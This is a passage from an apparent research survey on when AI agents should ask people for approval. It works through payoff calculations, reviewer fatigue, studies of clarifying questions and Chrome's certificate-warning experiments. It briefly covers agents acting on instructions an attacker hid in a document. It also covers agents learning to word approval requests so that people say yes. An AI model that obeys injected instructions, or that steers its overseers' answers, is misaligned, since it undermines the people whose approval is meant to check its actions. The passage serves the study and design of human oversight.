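Asking less often works better here partly because legacy code can't do much damage. When the agent asks only about modern code, the person can also infer from being asked that the code is modern. If the agent could tell the person which kind of code it has, the person could approve only the two good combinations, and the average would rise to 2.

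Garber and colleagues show that an agent should sometimes ask less often when the person is better informed. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the agent should ask about both kinds of code if the person sees only the first digit of the version number. If the person sees the full number, the agent should ask about only one kind and run the other without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

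These results assume that the agent and the person share the same goals, answering takes no effort, the person is rational, and there is only one decision to make. Approval requests often violate at least two of these assumptions, since answering takes attention and people make predictable mistakes. If the agent is following instructions that an attacker hid in a document, the assumption of shared goals fails too, and the agent's own judgment that a question is unnecessary carries no weight.

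The game's payoffs also give permission no value of its own, since an action is worth the same whether the person allowed it or the agent went ahead alone. The result that an agent never needs to wait for an uninformed person is therefore only about information. The shop owner can't judge the certificate, but still has a claim to decide what happens to the shop's software.

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, studies a case where the agent has discovered a danger that the person can't see. A warehouse robot is about to pull an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a shelf bracket is failing, but the operator on the floor has no way of knowing this. If the rack is sound, the retrieval is worth 430 to the operator on average, and if the bracket fails, it costs her 840. She puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, so for her the retrieval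 is worth

0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49

The human would let the robot go ahead if it asked, so asking would incur a penalty of 100 without changing the outcome. The robot therefore doesn't ask, and the stack will probably fall.

The outcome is different if the operator knows that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. She then infers from the question that something is wrong and stops the retrieval, without needing to understand shelf brackets. She would step in if she thought the chance of a hazard was above about 34%, and the question raises her estimate to 100%. Tong suggests that the same could happen when a coding agent finds a hidden bug and asks a chief executive who has no technical training.

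This only works if questions are rare, because someone who has to approve every command has no reason to treat the next request as a warning. Tong's robot is also artificially limited, because it can go ahead or ask but can't decide to stop. A real agent that had discovered the failing bracket could leave the item on the shelf.

### One decision in numbers

Suppose an action would gain 1 if it is safe and lose 100 if it is harmful, and the agent puts the chance of harm at 2%. The payoffs are measured against stopping, so stopping yields 0. Acting without asking yields

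0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 100 = −1.02

If the agent has to decide alone, it should stop. A perfect reviewer would approve the action only when it is safe, so asking one would yield 0.98, which is the most any answer can be worth.

For a fallible reviewer, the formula from Wängberg and colleagues becomes

value of asking = 0.98 × legitimate approval rate × 1 − 0.02 × unsafe approval rate × 100

At Claude Code's approval rates of 97% for ordinary requests and 86.4% for dangerous ones, asking yields 0.95 − 1.73, or about −0.78, which is better than acting without asking but worse than stopping. At the rates for Yan's first group, 94.1% and 40.3%, asking yields 0.92 − 0.81, or about +0.12, so the agent should ask.

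The threshold between the two cases is a likelihood ratio. Asking beats stopping when 0.98 × the legitimate approval rate is greater than 2 × the unsafe approval rate. Dividing both sides by 0.98 and by the unsafe approval rate gives

legitimate approval rate ÷ unsafe approval rate > 2 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 2.04

The left side is the likelihood ratio of a yes, which is about 1.12 with the Claude Code rates and 2.3 with Yan's.

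With these payoffs, acting breaks even when the chance of harm is 1 in 101, or 0.99%, so a yes justifies acting only if it lowers the risk from 2% to below that. A yes lowers it to only 1.8% with the Claude Code rates, but to about 0.87% with Yan's.

Yan's result passes the test by a small margin. If the unsafe approval rate were 46.1%, as it was in the experiment's second group, the advantage would disappear. The rates also come from requests such as buying travel insurance for 12 dollars, and people might be more careful about an action that could do a hundred times as much harm as good. The Claude Code figures are uncertain because they combine answers from customers and paid testers.

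When the action is less risky, the agent's default changes. At a 0.5% chance of harm, acting without asking yields 0.995 − 0.5, or about +0.50, so an agent deciding alone should go ahead. A yes then changes nothing, and the question can help only through a no. The reviewer does some good by refusing harmful actions and some damage by refusing safe ones. Asking beats acting when the good outweighs the damage:

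(1 − unsafe approval rate) ÷ (1 − legitimate approval rate) > 0.995 ÷ 0.5 = 1.99

The left side is the likelihood ratio of a no. It is about 4.5 with the Claude Code rates and 10 with Yan's, so both satisfy the condition. These reviewers are worth asking about an action with a 0.5% risk, even though their approval isn't enough to justify one with a 2% risk.

If the chance of harm is 0.05%, a no would need a ratio of about 20, and neither group reaches it. Both would refuse too many safe actions for the few harmful ones they caught.

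| Chance of harm | Stopping | Acting | Asking, Claude Code rates | Asking, Yan's rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | −1.02 | −0.78 | +0.12 |
| 0.5% | 0 | +0.50 | +0.53 | +0.73 |
| 0.05% | 0 | +0.95 | +0.93 | +0.92 |

With these payoffs, asking is the best choice only when the risk is between about 0.2% and 1.1% using the Claude Code rates, or between about 0.1% and 2.3% using Yan's. The agent should act if the risk is below this range and stop if it is above. A better reviewer widens the range, and if both likelihood ratios are 1, there is no range in which asking is best.

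For other stakes, let h be the chance of harm, G the gain if the action is safe and H the loss if it is harmful. The two tests become:

- If the agent would otherwise stop, it should ask when the likelihood ratio of a yes is greater than hH ÷ [(1 − h)G].
- If the agent would otherwise act, it should ask when the likelihood ratio of a no is greater than (1 − h)G ÷ (hH).

The two thresholds are reciprocals. When the expected gain and the expected loss are equal, both thresholds are 1, and any reviewer who responds at all to the danger is worth asking. The further apart the expected gain and loss are, the better the reviewer has to be to be worth asking.

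All of this depends on the agent's estimate of the risk. An agent that puts the chance of harm at 0.05% when it is really 2% will act without asking when it should have stopped. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. If the estimate is uncertain, a designer can check whether the decision would be the same across the whole plausible range. With Yan's rates, the agent should ask at any risk between 0.2% and 2%, so a rough estimate is enough. The Claude Code rates leave much less room for error.

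### What each question costs the next one

The calculation so far leaves out the time that answers take. If a gain of 1 stands for ten minutes of saved work, the advantage of 0.12 with Yan's rates equals about 70 seconds. Yan's participants took about eight seconds per decision, so asking would still be worthwhile.

The effect on later questions is harder to see and may be larger. Suppose that each extra question makes the reviewer slightly more careless, and raises the unsafe approval rate by a tenth of a percentage point for the next 100 requests. If those requests carry the same risk and stakes, the expected cost is

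100 × 0.02 × 0.001 × 100 = 0.2

That is more than the 0.12 the question was worth, so the agent should stop without asking. The figure of a tenth of a point per question is invented, but it isn't unreasonably high. In Anthropic's experiment, refusals of dangerous commands fell by about 12 points between the early requests and those made after 50 or more others. If fatigue caused the whole drop, which nobody has shown, each request could have lowered refusals by as much as a quarter of a point.

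Turan simulated this effect in June 2026 for *Oversight Has a Capacity*, using 125 actions by coding agents, most of them chosen to be hard to classify. Turan labelled 83 of the 125 as needing approval or as too dangerous to run. A *guard*, which combines fixed rules with a language model, gives each action a risk score and escalates those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. A dangerous action can get through if the guard fails to escalate it or if the reviewer approves it.

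The reviewer makes no mistakes on the first C requests, where C is their capacity. After that, their chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 reaches 20% at the 65th request.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at that rate | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
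|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, the guard lets through the fewest dangerous actions, 42%, when it escalates 64% of all actions. If it escalates everything, a person reviews every action, but 57% of the dangerous ones get through.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data from real people, so the simulation can't show whether real reviewers behave this way or how many requests they can handle. The simulated reviewer never recovers during the session, which probably exaggerates the fatigue. On the other hand, no real reviewer is perfect even when fresh. Turan also labeled two-thirds of the actions dangerous, a far higher share than an agent would normally propose.

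Asking less helps in this simulation only because the guard can distinguish some harmless actions from dangerous ones. Leaving out harmless requests keeps the reviewer fresh for the others. Each request has at least a 20% chance of catching a danger, so a guard that skipped actions at random would let more danger through the more it skipped. A designer whose guard is little better than chance therefore can't make people safer just by asking them less.

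Some designs limit the reviewer's workload directly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, by level of risk and period of time. When requests exceed it, the system has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or bring in more reviewers. Slowing or pausing agents reduces the work to be reviewed, whereas a guard with a higher threshold would let more actions run unreviewed. The paper gives no figure for the limit, so a designer would have to find one by testing how detection changes with workload.

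### Systems that ration attention

*Learning to defer* is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns which cases to handle itself and which to pass to a person. Most methods assume that the person performs equally well all day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, a system that drops this assumption.

FALCON classifies a series of images and decides whether to pass each one to a person, based on the image and how many it has already passed on in that session. Training rewards correct classifications by either the system or the person, and penalises the system if the person's total workload falls outside a chosen range. Because every image passed on affects the person's later accuracy, training encourages the system to save their attention for images where it will help most.

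The people are simulated, and their accuracy rises during a short warm-up, then falls along an S-shaped curve. In a test with photographs in 100 categories, it peaks at 80% to 100% and can eventually fall to between 40% and 50%. The image classifier alone gets about 65% right, so a person is more accurate than the classifier when fresh but less accurate when exhausted. A fixed rule such as "ask whenever the classifier is unsure" doesn't account for this change.

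On four sets of images, FALCON was more accurate than earlier methods at every division of the work between person and machine. The test favours it somewhat, since the simulated people tire along the same kind of curve as in FALCON's training. They also make mistakes as often on easy images as on hard ones, and they don't recover until the next session. The larger obstacle to using FALCON for approval requests is that it learns from images with known labels, while people often disagree about whether an agent's action was acceptable.

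Other work concerns clarifying questions, which an agent asks because it lacks a fact or doesn't know what the user wants. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the agent estimates how much an answer would improve its result and asks only if this outweighs the user's effort in answering. In tests that included medical diagnosis and flight booking, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives.

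Agents can find it hard to make such estimates, though. In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues tested an adapted version of the method on customer-service tasks with simulated users. It lowered the agents' average task score from 49.4 to 47.4 out of 100 without saving the users any attention. A cruder method, a fixed limit of one to three questions per task, worked better. It reduced demands on users' attention by 36% to 73%, and the agents kept 86% to 94% of the score they earned with unlimited questions.

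The measure of attention in that study counts each question and adds a penalty if the question is hard to read or not worth asking. A question is worth asking only if the answer is missing from the conversation, the agent can't look it up, the task needs it, and the user can supply it. "Disable certificate verification?" fails the last condition if the agent is asking to find out whether the connection is safe.

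*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tests agents on optimisation problems with some facts missing, and uses a solver to calculate the exact value of asking about each fact, based on how much it could change the best decision. In the control cases, the missing fact doesn't change the best plan, so a good agent shouldn't ask about it. A solver is rarely available for approval requests, but a designer can apply the same check by writing down what the agent would do after each possible answer and seeing whether those actions differ.

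The timing of a question matters when several agents share one person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that can each search for a missing fact, ask the person, or do work that doesn't depend on that fact. The person is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time. An agent with other work to do may be better off asking early, because the person can answer while the agent works. If the agent finds the fact first, it withdraws the question.

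Wang and colleagues prove that no ranking based on each agent's own situation can always identify the best question to answer next, because the best choice also depends on the rest of the queue. Their scheduling method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other, and it reduced total costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three common rules. But Wang and colleagues assume that every answer is correct. A scheduler for approval requests would also have to account for the chance that the person approves something harmful, and for how that chance changes as the queue grows.

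The limit on questions in *Ask Less, Ask Better* has a similar gap. It didn't count confirmations required by company rules, so the study doesn't show that agents can safely ask for fewer approvals. Agents that reached the limit continued without an answer. That is reasonable when the question is which shirt colour the customer prefers, but it is the worst of the three choices when the action has a 2% chance of a loss a hundred times the gain.

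## Asking about what the person does know

"Disable certificate verification?" combines the questions of whether the connection is safe and how badly the shop needs its checkout today. The owner can't answer the first but knows more than anyone about the second. The agent can inspect the connection, but nothing on the server shows whether the shop has a big sale this afternoon.

### Splitting the checkout question

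The agent can start by listing what it would need to know to choose well, and who could find out.

| What the agent needs to know | Who can find out | How |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the fault is the expiry date, the web address or the signer | The agent | Read the certificate |
| Whether the shop's list of trusted signers is out of date | The agent | Compare it with the current list |
| Whether the payment company's server shows everyone the same certificate | The agent | Connect from a different network |
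| Whether the payment company announced a change | The owner | Ask them to search their email |
| Whether the shop can do without card payments until tomorrow | The owner | Ask |

The third check matters because an impostor on the shop's network would show the same false certificate every time the agent looked from there. The fourth row contains a fact that only the owner can look up. The agent therefore has to separate what it can find out for itself from what only the person can tell it, which includes a few facts as well as preferences.

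Suppose the certificate expired last night and looks the same from every network. The payment company has probably forgotten to renew it and will do so soon. The agent can ask the owner, "Can the shop stay offline until tomorrow?" If the owner says yes, the agent waits; if not, it looks for another way to take payments, such as emailing customers payment links from the payment company's own website. The agent keeps verification on in both cases.

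An owner in the middle of a big sale would answer this question differently from one expecting three orders, so the agent learns something it needs to know from the answer, which it wouldn't from a yes to the original question.

### Asking the user or checking the world

*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called PROUR that makes this kind of split automatically. Before each step, it chooses whether to act, ask the user, or check facts with read-only tools.

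To decide, a language model proposes five interpretations of what the user wants. For each one, it estimates how likely various next actions are to be the right one. PROUR then measures the uncertainty of each set of estimates by its *entropy*, which is 0 if one action is certain and 1 bit if two are equally likely:

world-side uncertainty = average entropy of the five sets of estimates

user-side uncertainty = entropy of the five sets averaged together − world-side uncertainty

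In a simplified checkout example with two interpretations, the owner either needs payments today or is happy to wait. If the agent has already read the certificate, it knows to set up payment links in the first case and wait in the second. Its estimates under each interpretation have an entropy of 0, but averaging them gives two equally likely actions and an entropy of 1 bit. All the uncertainty is about what the owner needs, so the agent should ask.

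If the agent hasn't read the certificate, it may be equally likely to update the list of signers or report an impostor, whatever the owner wants. Each set then has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does their average. The user-side uncertainty is 0, so the agent should look at the certificate.

If user-side uncertainty is above a threshold, PROUR asks the user. If not, it checks the facts when world-side uncertainty is above a second threshold, and otherwise acts. It considers user-side uncertainty first because the user's goal can determine which facts matter. For example, an agent can't usefully search for a "later" flight until it knows what the customer means by "later".

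The main test was τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for an online shop and an airline in which a language model plays the customer. The agent was the same small model for every method in this table.

| Method | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 17.4% | 28.9 |
| Best earlier method | 23.6% | 23.5 |
| PROUR, asking the user only | 25.2% | 23.2 |
| PROUR, checking facts only | 22.9% | 30.7 |
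| PROUR, choosing between them | 28.2% | 21.3 |

With a stronger agent, success rose from 37.1% to 48.2%. On a newer version of the benchmark, PROUR solved 29.0% of tasks without retraining, compared with 27.2% for the best earlier method. The improvement over the unaided agent is large, but the advantage of choosing between the two sources is less certain, because PROUR solved about five more of the 165 tasks than the version that only asked the user.

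Li, Zhang and colleagues also classified 19,022 steps from τ-bench records where something was uncertain. The agent could have resolved the uncertainty from records, company rules, calculation or the conversation so far in 89.1% of them, while the other 10.9% required information from the customer. In 645 steps, the agent asked the customer for information that its tools could have supplied. Customer-service agents have unusually complete databases, so the proportions will differ elsewhere, but the results suggest that many questions should never reach a person.

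PROUR measures uncertainty about the next action, not how dangerous that action is. If every interpretation led the model to disable certificate verification, both measures would be 0 and the agent would go ahead. A designer would therefore need a separate rule for stopping before risky actions. PROUR excludes confirmations required by company policy from its routing.

### Questions people can answer

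An agent can correctly decide that it needs information from the user but then ask for something the user doesn't know. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this problem using 500 software bug reports. They had a model remove some information from the reports, and other models then asked questions to recover it.

A question counted as answerable if a language model judged that the answer appeared in the full report but not in the shortened one. This definition only approximates what the person knows, since people leave things out of reports and could often find out more if asked.

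Four features distinguished answerable questions from unanswerable ones, although the differences were small on average.

| Feature of an answerable question | Example | Unanswerable counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for evidence the person can share | The error trace | The order in which internal components run |
| Asks for a specific value | The Python version in use | The best version to use |
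| Asks for something small | A ten-line script that shows the fault | A description of the whole system |
| Asks for something the person can do or see | The output of a test | What would happen after a redesign |

The shop owner could forward an email from the payment company or read out an error message. But the owner would have to understand the system to answer "Is the certificate chain valid?", much as with the question about internal components.

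Vijayvargiya and colleagues then trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask better questions. They rewarded it for asking questions that were answerable, specific to the report, not already answered, and about the kinds of information that most affected success. A simulated user answered its questions from the full report, and a separate coding agent tried to fix the fault.

| Questions from | Faults fixed | Questions per report |
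|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| CLARITI trained without the answerability reward | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

Without the answerability reward, asking questions was barely better than asking none. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering the agent's instructions, but their own figures make that explanation doubtful. Removing the reward lowered the share of answerable questions only from 37.3% to 34.1%, and an early version of CLARITI with a share of 38.2% fixed just 24.2% of the faults. To be useful, a question has to be answerable and its answer has to matter for the task.

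Even CLARITI's questions were mostly unanswerable by this definition, but it sometimes asked nothing when it had no good question. For one report, GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions, while CLARITI asked no questions at all.

### Choosing the question that could change the decision

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, present a method called REVOIR that compares possible questions by how much their answers would improve the agent's next action. It works in four steps:

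1. A language model lists several things the user might want and weights each by how well it fits the conversation.
2. The model proposes several questions and simulates how a user with each of those aims would reply.
3. For each simulated reply, REVOIR revises the weights and estimates how good the agent's next action would then be.
4. It subtracts the effort of reading and answering, and asks the best question only if that beats acting immediately.

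An invented example shows why this differs from trying to remove as much uncertainty as possible. The agent at the broken checkout can wait until tomorrow or set up payment links today, which takes staff time worth 100 dollars. Waiting loses 20 dollars of sales on an ordinary day and 500 dollars during a sale, and the agent puts the chance of a sale at 30%. The expected cost of waiting is therefore

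0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 500 = 164 dollars

An agent deciding alone should set up the links for 100 dollars. If it first asks whether the shop can wait, it can wait on ordinary days and use the links during a sale, which brings the expected cost down to

0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 100 = 44 dollars

The question about waiting saves 56 dollars on average and removes 0.88 bits of uncertainty. If the agent instead asked whether most customers pay by credit or debit card, and considered both equally likely, the answer would remove 1 bit. But it would save nothing, because it wouldn't change what the agent does.

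Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with two methods designed only to reduce uncertainty, using ambiguous trivia questions. With one of the models they tested, those methods asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR and gave answers of similar quality.

The main result comes from simulated cooking tasks where users had unstated preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model trained to ask questions on these tasks satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. An agent that always asked did about six points worse than REVOIR.

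REVOIR also handled some inattention. In one version of the trivia test, the simulated user brushed off a fifth of the questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR still gave the best answers of the methods tested when its first answer was final. But an agent can recognise a brush-off as a non-answer, whereas a "yes" clicked without reading looks the same as a considered one, so we can't infer much about approval requests from this test.

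When users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, REVOIR asked fewer questions because a mistake mattered less. That makes sense for trivia but would be a poor policy for customers' card details, because a correction can't undo a leak. An agent using this method for risky actions has to include such irreversible harm when it estimates each action's value.

### When the answer is wrong

Tests of question-asking often use a simulated user who always knows the answer, whereas real people misremember, guess and change their minds. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), for example, the simulated user replies to the agent's question with exactly the information that the researchers removed from the task.

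In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested nine models as agents with users who could give wrong answers. These users were also simulated, with a language model playing 44 characters, including older adults, experts and people with a deadline. It rewrote each of 74 web tasks in the character's own words and answered the agent's questions.

In one case, the agent asked what year a booking or similar task was for. All four characters answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and every run failed. The agent succeeded when it received the original instructions and asked no questions.

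Across the benchmark, 9% of the simulated users' answers conflicted with the task. Runs with a conflicting answer scored an average of 0.14 out of 1, compared with 0.29 for the others. Some of that gap may exist because agents ask more questions on harder tasks, so the gap doesn't show how much the conflicting answers lowered scores.

A further experiment gives better evidence, though it is small. Li, Cao and colleagues made GPT-6 Astra ask at least one question before acting. On 36 tasks whose original instructions were complete, the average score fell from 0.583 to 0.472. Five tasks went from success to failure, and one went from failure to success. In all five that became failures, the simulated user had added a condition that wasn't in the task, such as wanting a confirmation message before the agent hired someone. The drop could still be due to chance.

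Forced questions didn't help with the characters' incomplete requests either, and the score fell from 0.434 to 0.421. This may be partly because of what the models asked. Of the 609 questions the nine models asked in the main experiment, only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already said.

Real users might not make the same mistakes. The model playing them had instructions to invent a plausible answer when the task didn't provide one, and 78% of its answers added details. Someone asked about a booking in 2026 would reasonably say 2026, so the wrong year is partly a result of the website's old data. But simulated users may also be too helpful. Li, Cao and colleagues cite a study that replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench with 451 people and found that the simulated customers had given more complete information at the start.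 This is also a reason for caution about PROUR's results.

The failure over the year does suggest an improvement, which is to check the website before asking. The year the person wants is a preference, but the agent could have checked for itself which years the website covers. It could then have said that only 2024 was available and asked whether that was acceptable. PROUR's rule of asking the user first would have been wrong here. It is usually better to look first when the search is quick and will narrow the choices, and to ask first when the agent doesn't know what to search for.

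An agent should also check answers about facts when it can. If the shop owner says the payment company renewed its certificate last week, the agent can read the expiry date. If the date doesn't match what the owner said, the agent should point this out instead of quietly following the owner's version.

### Preferences that depend on the risk

Sometimes the agent can't establish the facts. Suppose the certificate has an unfamiliar signer, the payment company's helpline is closed until morning, and the agent puts the chance of an impostor at 2%. Payment links won't work because the company's website is down too. Reopening the checkout tonight would mean accepting a 2% risk of exposing customers' card details.

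The agent can't decide how to weigh that risk against a night's sales just by inspecting the server, because the answer depends partly on values. But the owner can't give a considered answer without knowing what might happen to the customers. An owner who knows only about the lost sales may sincerely feel sure that losing them is unacceptable, then change their mind on learning that thieves could use the stolen cards.

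An agent can test a question by checking whether either answer would lead it to do something whose danger the person hasn't understood. "Can the shop stay offline until tomorrow?" passes if a "no" would lead the agent to use payment links, but fails if it would lead the agent to turn off verification, because the agent would then be asking the original question in friendlier words.

The agent can also find out how much the person understands before relying on their preference. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) suggests asking the person to explain their answer or the difference between two similar ideas. For example, the agent could ask the owner how a fault in the payment system differs from someone intercepting payments. An owner who sees no difference isn't ready to choose between a night's sales and the customers' safety.

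### How the choice of question can steer the answer

An agent could ask a shop owner "Can the shop stay offline until tomorrow?" or "Do you want customers to be able to pay tonight?" Both questions concern the same decision, and the owner could easily say yes to both, but the agent would wait after the first yes and go ahead after the second. People do push back on matters they understand. For example, Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans. But the shop owner can't object to an option the agent never mentioned.

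An agent could learn to word its questions to get a yes without anybody intending it. If it needs approval before it can act, and its training rewards finished tasks but doesn't penalize later harm, such wording will earn more reward. The benchmarks for PROUR, CLARITI and REVOIR can't measure this effect, because their simulated users have fixed aims and the score depends on meeting them. The closest evidence is the experiment by Herdağdelen and colleagues, in which specialists usually chose the method an agent favoured. That agent influenced people through its recommendations, so the effect of question wording alone could be larger or smaller.

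Designers can limit steering by making the agent commit to an action for each possible answer and show those actions to the person. For the checkout, the request could read: "Card payments should work again tomorrow. I can wait, which means no card sales tonight, or help you email payment links, which will take you about an hour. Which do you prefer?" The owner can then see what each choice involves and suggest a third.

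They can also give different wordings to different groups of people, as in the tests of approval requests. If reversing the question changes many of the decisions, the answers reflect the wording more than any settled preference, and the agent shouldn't rely on them for anything important.

Finally, an answer should authorise only the action that the agent described. An owner who says "we can't wait until tomorrow" has told the agent that the delay is a serious problem, but has not agreed to turn off the certificate check.

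## Explaining the risk so that the person can judge it

Sometimes an agent can't replace a question about risk with one about something the person already knows. The owner of the broken checkout, for example, can't weigh a night's sales against a 2% chance of an impostor without learning what the certificate check protects.

Browser makers have been trying to explain the same check to the public for years, and Google measured the results.

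### Two experiments on Chrome's certificate warning

In August 2013, Firefox users clicked through certificate warnings about half as often as Chrome users. To find out why, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues randomly assigned Chrome users to one of seven warnings, three of which copied Firefox's design, and recorded 130,754 responses (*Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, 2014).

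| Warning shown in Chrome | Click-through rate |
|---|---|
| Chrome's usual warning | 67.9% |
| The same, with a drawing of a policeman | 68.9% |
| The same, with a drawing of a criminal | 66.5% |
| The same, with a red traffic light | 68.8% |
| Copy of Firefox's warning, including its human figure | 56.1% |
| The copy without the human figure | 55.9% |
| The copy in Google's colours and button styles | 55.8% |

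The pictures of a face looking out of the screen made almost no difference, although the researchers had hoped they would make people more careful, as pictures of watching eyes do in some psychology experiments. The extra click in the Firefox copies also made almost no difference, since 98% of the people who made the first click made the second.

Something else in Firefox's warning lowered the click-through rate by about 12 percentage points. The researchers had ruled out the picture, the extra click and the styling, so they suspected the text, the layout or the choice of which button to emphasise.

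A second experiment separated the effect of the text from that of the design. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) rewrote Chrome's warning in simpler language. The old text said that the computer's operating system didn't trust the certificate's issuer. The new text warned that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords, messages or credit cards. By a standard readability formula, the new text required a sixth-grade education and the old text an eleventh-grade one.

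They tested understanding with 7,537 survey responses, which also covered the warnings of three other browsers. One question asked whether someone who ignored the warning while checking email risked getting malware or having a hacker read the email. The second answer is correct, because the danger comes from someone on the network. With the old text 37.7% of people chose it, and with the new text 49.2% did, which is close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

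Another question asked what a hacker could see if someone ignored the warning on a bank's website. With either text, 18% correctly chose bank statements, and more than 60% chose an option that also included the documents on that person's computer. People did better at judging when a warning was likely to be real. With both texts, they thought an attack was more likely when someone was paying bills than when someone was watching films.

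The researchers then put the new warning into test versions of Chrome. Of the people who saw the old text in the old design, 30.9% turned back. With the new text, only 32.1% turned back in the old design, but 58.3% did in a new design that had a bright blue button for returning to safety and hid the link for proceeding behind the word "Advanced".

This suggests that the design caused nearly all of the improvement, although the researchers didn't test the old text in the new design. About four months after the release, 61% of ordinary Chrome users were still turning back, so the improvement wasn't just due to novelty.

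### Informing people and steering them

The redesign led people to turn back, but they learned little about the danger from it. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues called this *opinionated design* and treated it as a fallback. They would have preferred people to understand the warning and decide for themselves.

The difference between informing people and steering them matters a lot to an agent that has to rely on their answers. Informing people should make them refuse more of the dangerous actions without refusing many more of the harmless ones, whereas steering can make them refuse more of both. We can't tell from the Chrome experiment which happened, because the researchers didn't know which warnings were due to real attacks.

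Suppose a redesign like Chrome's cut approvals of an agent's dangerous and harmless requests equally, by 40%. With the approval rates from Claude Code, the likelihood ratio of a yes would stay at 1.12. In the earlier payoff example, with a 2% chance of harm, the value of asking would rise from −0.78 to −0.47, which is still worse than the 0 the agent could get by stopping without asking.

Steering can still be sensible when people lose little by making the safe choice and most won't understand the danger. But some people may not find the hidden link and may switch to another browser, though Google saw no complaints about this. A designer can also use the same techniques to get people to agree, for example by making "Allow" the bright blue button.

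An agent can openly recommend the safe option, explain why, and keep the other option visible. If the person follows the recommendation, though, their choice shouldn't be logged as their own assessment of the risk.

Better information can also fail if it doesn't address the person's reason for disbelieving the warning. *Your Reputation Precedes You* (Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues, 2014) analysed 3.9 million malware warnings in Chrome. People clicked through 25.4% of warnings for sites they had visited before and 13.1% of those for new sites. In a survey of 1,397 people, participants said a well-known site was unlikely to contain malware, so the warning was probably a mistake. They didn't seem to realise that attackers can infect reputable sites.

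The shop owner may likewise think, "We've used that payment company for years." Telling the owner only that the connection may be unsafe doesn't address this belief. The explanation also has to make clear that the company may be honest and that the danger is somebody else pretending to be it.

### Four versions of an approval request

Hossain and colleagues measured the effect of adding evidence to approval requests. Eighty unpaid volunteers decided whether to let an agent take actions involving email, documents and purchasing. Each person made 12 decisions, for a total of 960. Half the requested actions would have broken a restriction the user had set, and half were harmless.

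The researchers assigned 20 people to each of four versions of the request:

1. The first was a conventional request with a short description of the action.
2. The second added the exact details, such as the file and the recipient.
3. The third added the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done, in order of time.
4. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but organised them around the consequence of the action.

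In the example of the auditor who should receive only summary totals, the fourth version of the screen displayed that restriction at the top, quoted directly. Text just above the buttons stated that the agent was about to send the auditor an attachment that came from raw invoice rows. The reviewer could open the log entries behind this statement. The screen didn't state that the action broke the rule, so the reviewer still had to judge whether it did.

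| Version | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension score | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| With exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| With instructions and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

Unsafe approvals fell by 30.8 percentage points from the first version to the last. Adding evidence accounted for 22.5 points of the fall, and organising it accounted for 8.3. The effect of organising the evidence is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between tasks, people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate it at a fall of 7.9 points, but the plausible range runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8.

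The organised version seemed to help with long jobs. In 12-step tasks, people approved 13 of 60 unsafe requests with it and 20 of 60 with only the log. But when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 with each version. A single sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files before reaching the one the agent wants to send.

Reviewing the evidence took more effort and time. People rated their mental workload, on a scale from 0 to 100, at 27 with the first version and 43 with the last. At the median times, 100 requests a day would take about 27 minutes with the first version and 55 with the last. The sessions lasted about 20 minutes, so they can't show whether people would keep reading all day. Half the requests were dangerous, a much higher share than reviewers would normally see, and people tend to miss more dangers when dangers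 are rare.

### What the extra evidence is worth

The rates in the table give the likelihood ratios and, for the same payoff example as before, the value of asking.

| Version | Likelihood ratio of a yes | Likelihood ratio of a no | Value of asking at a 2% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 1.67 | 5.4 | −0.20 |
| With exact details | 2.08 | 5.7 | +0.02 |
| With instructions and log | 2.69 | 5.4 | +0.21 |
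| Organised by consequence | 3.55 | 5.4 | +0.36 |

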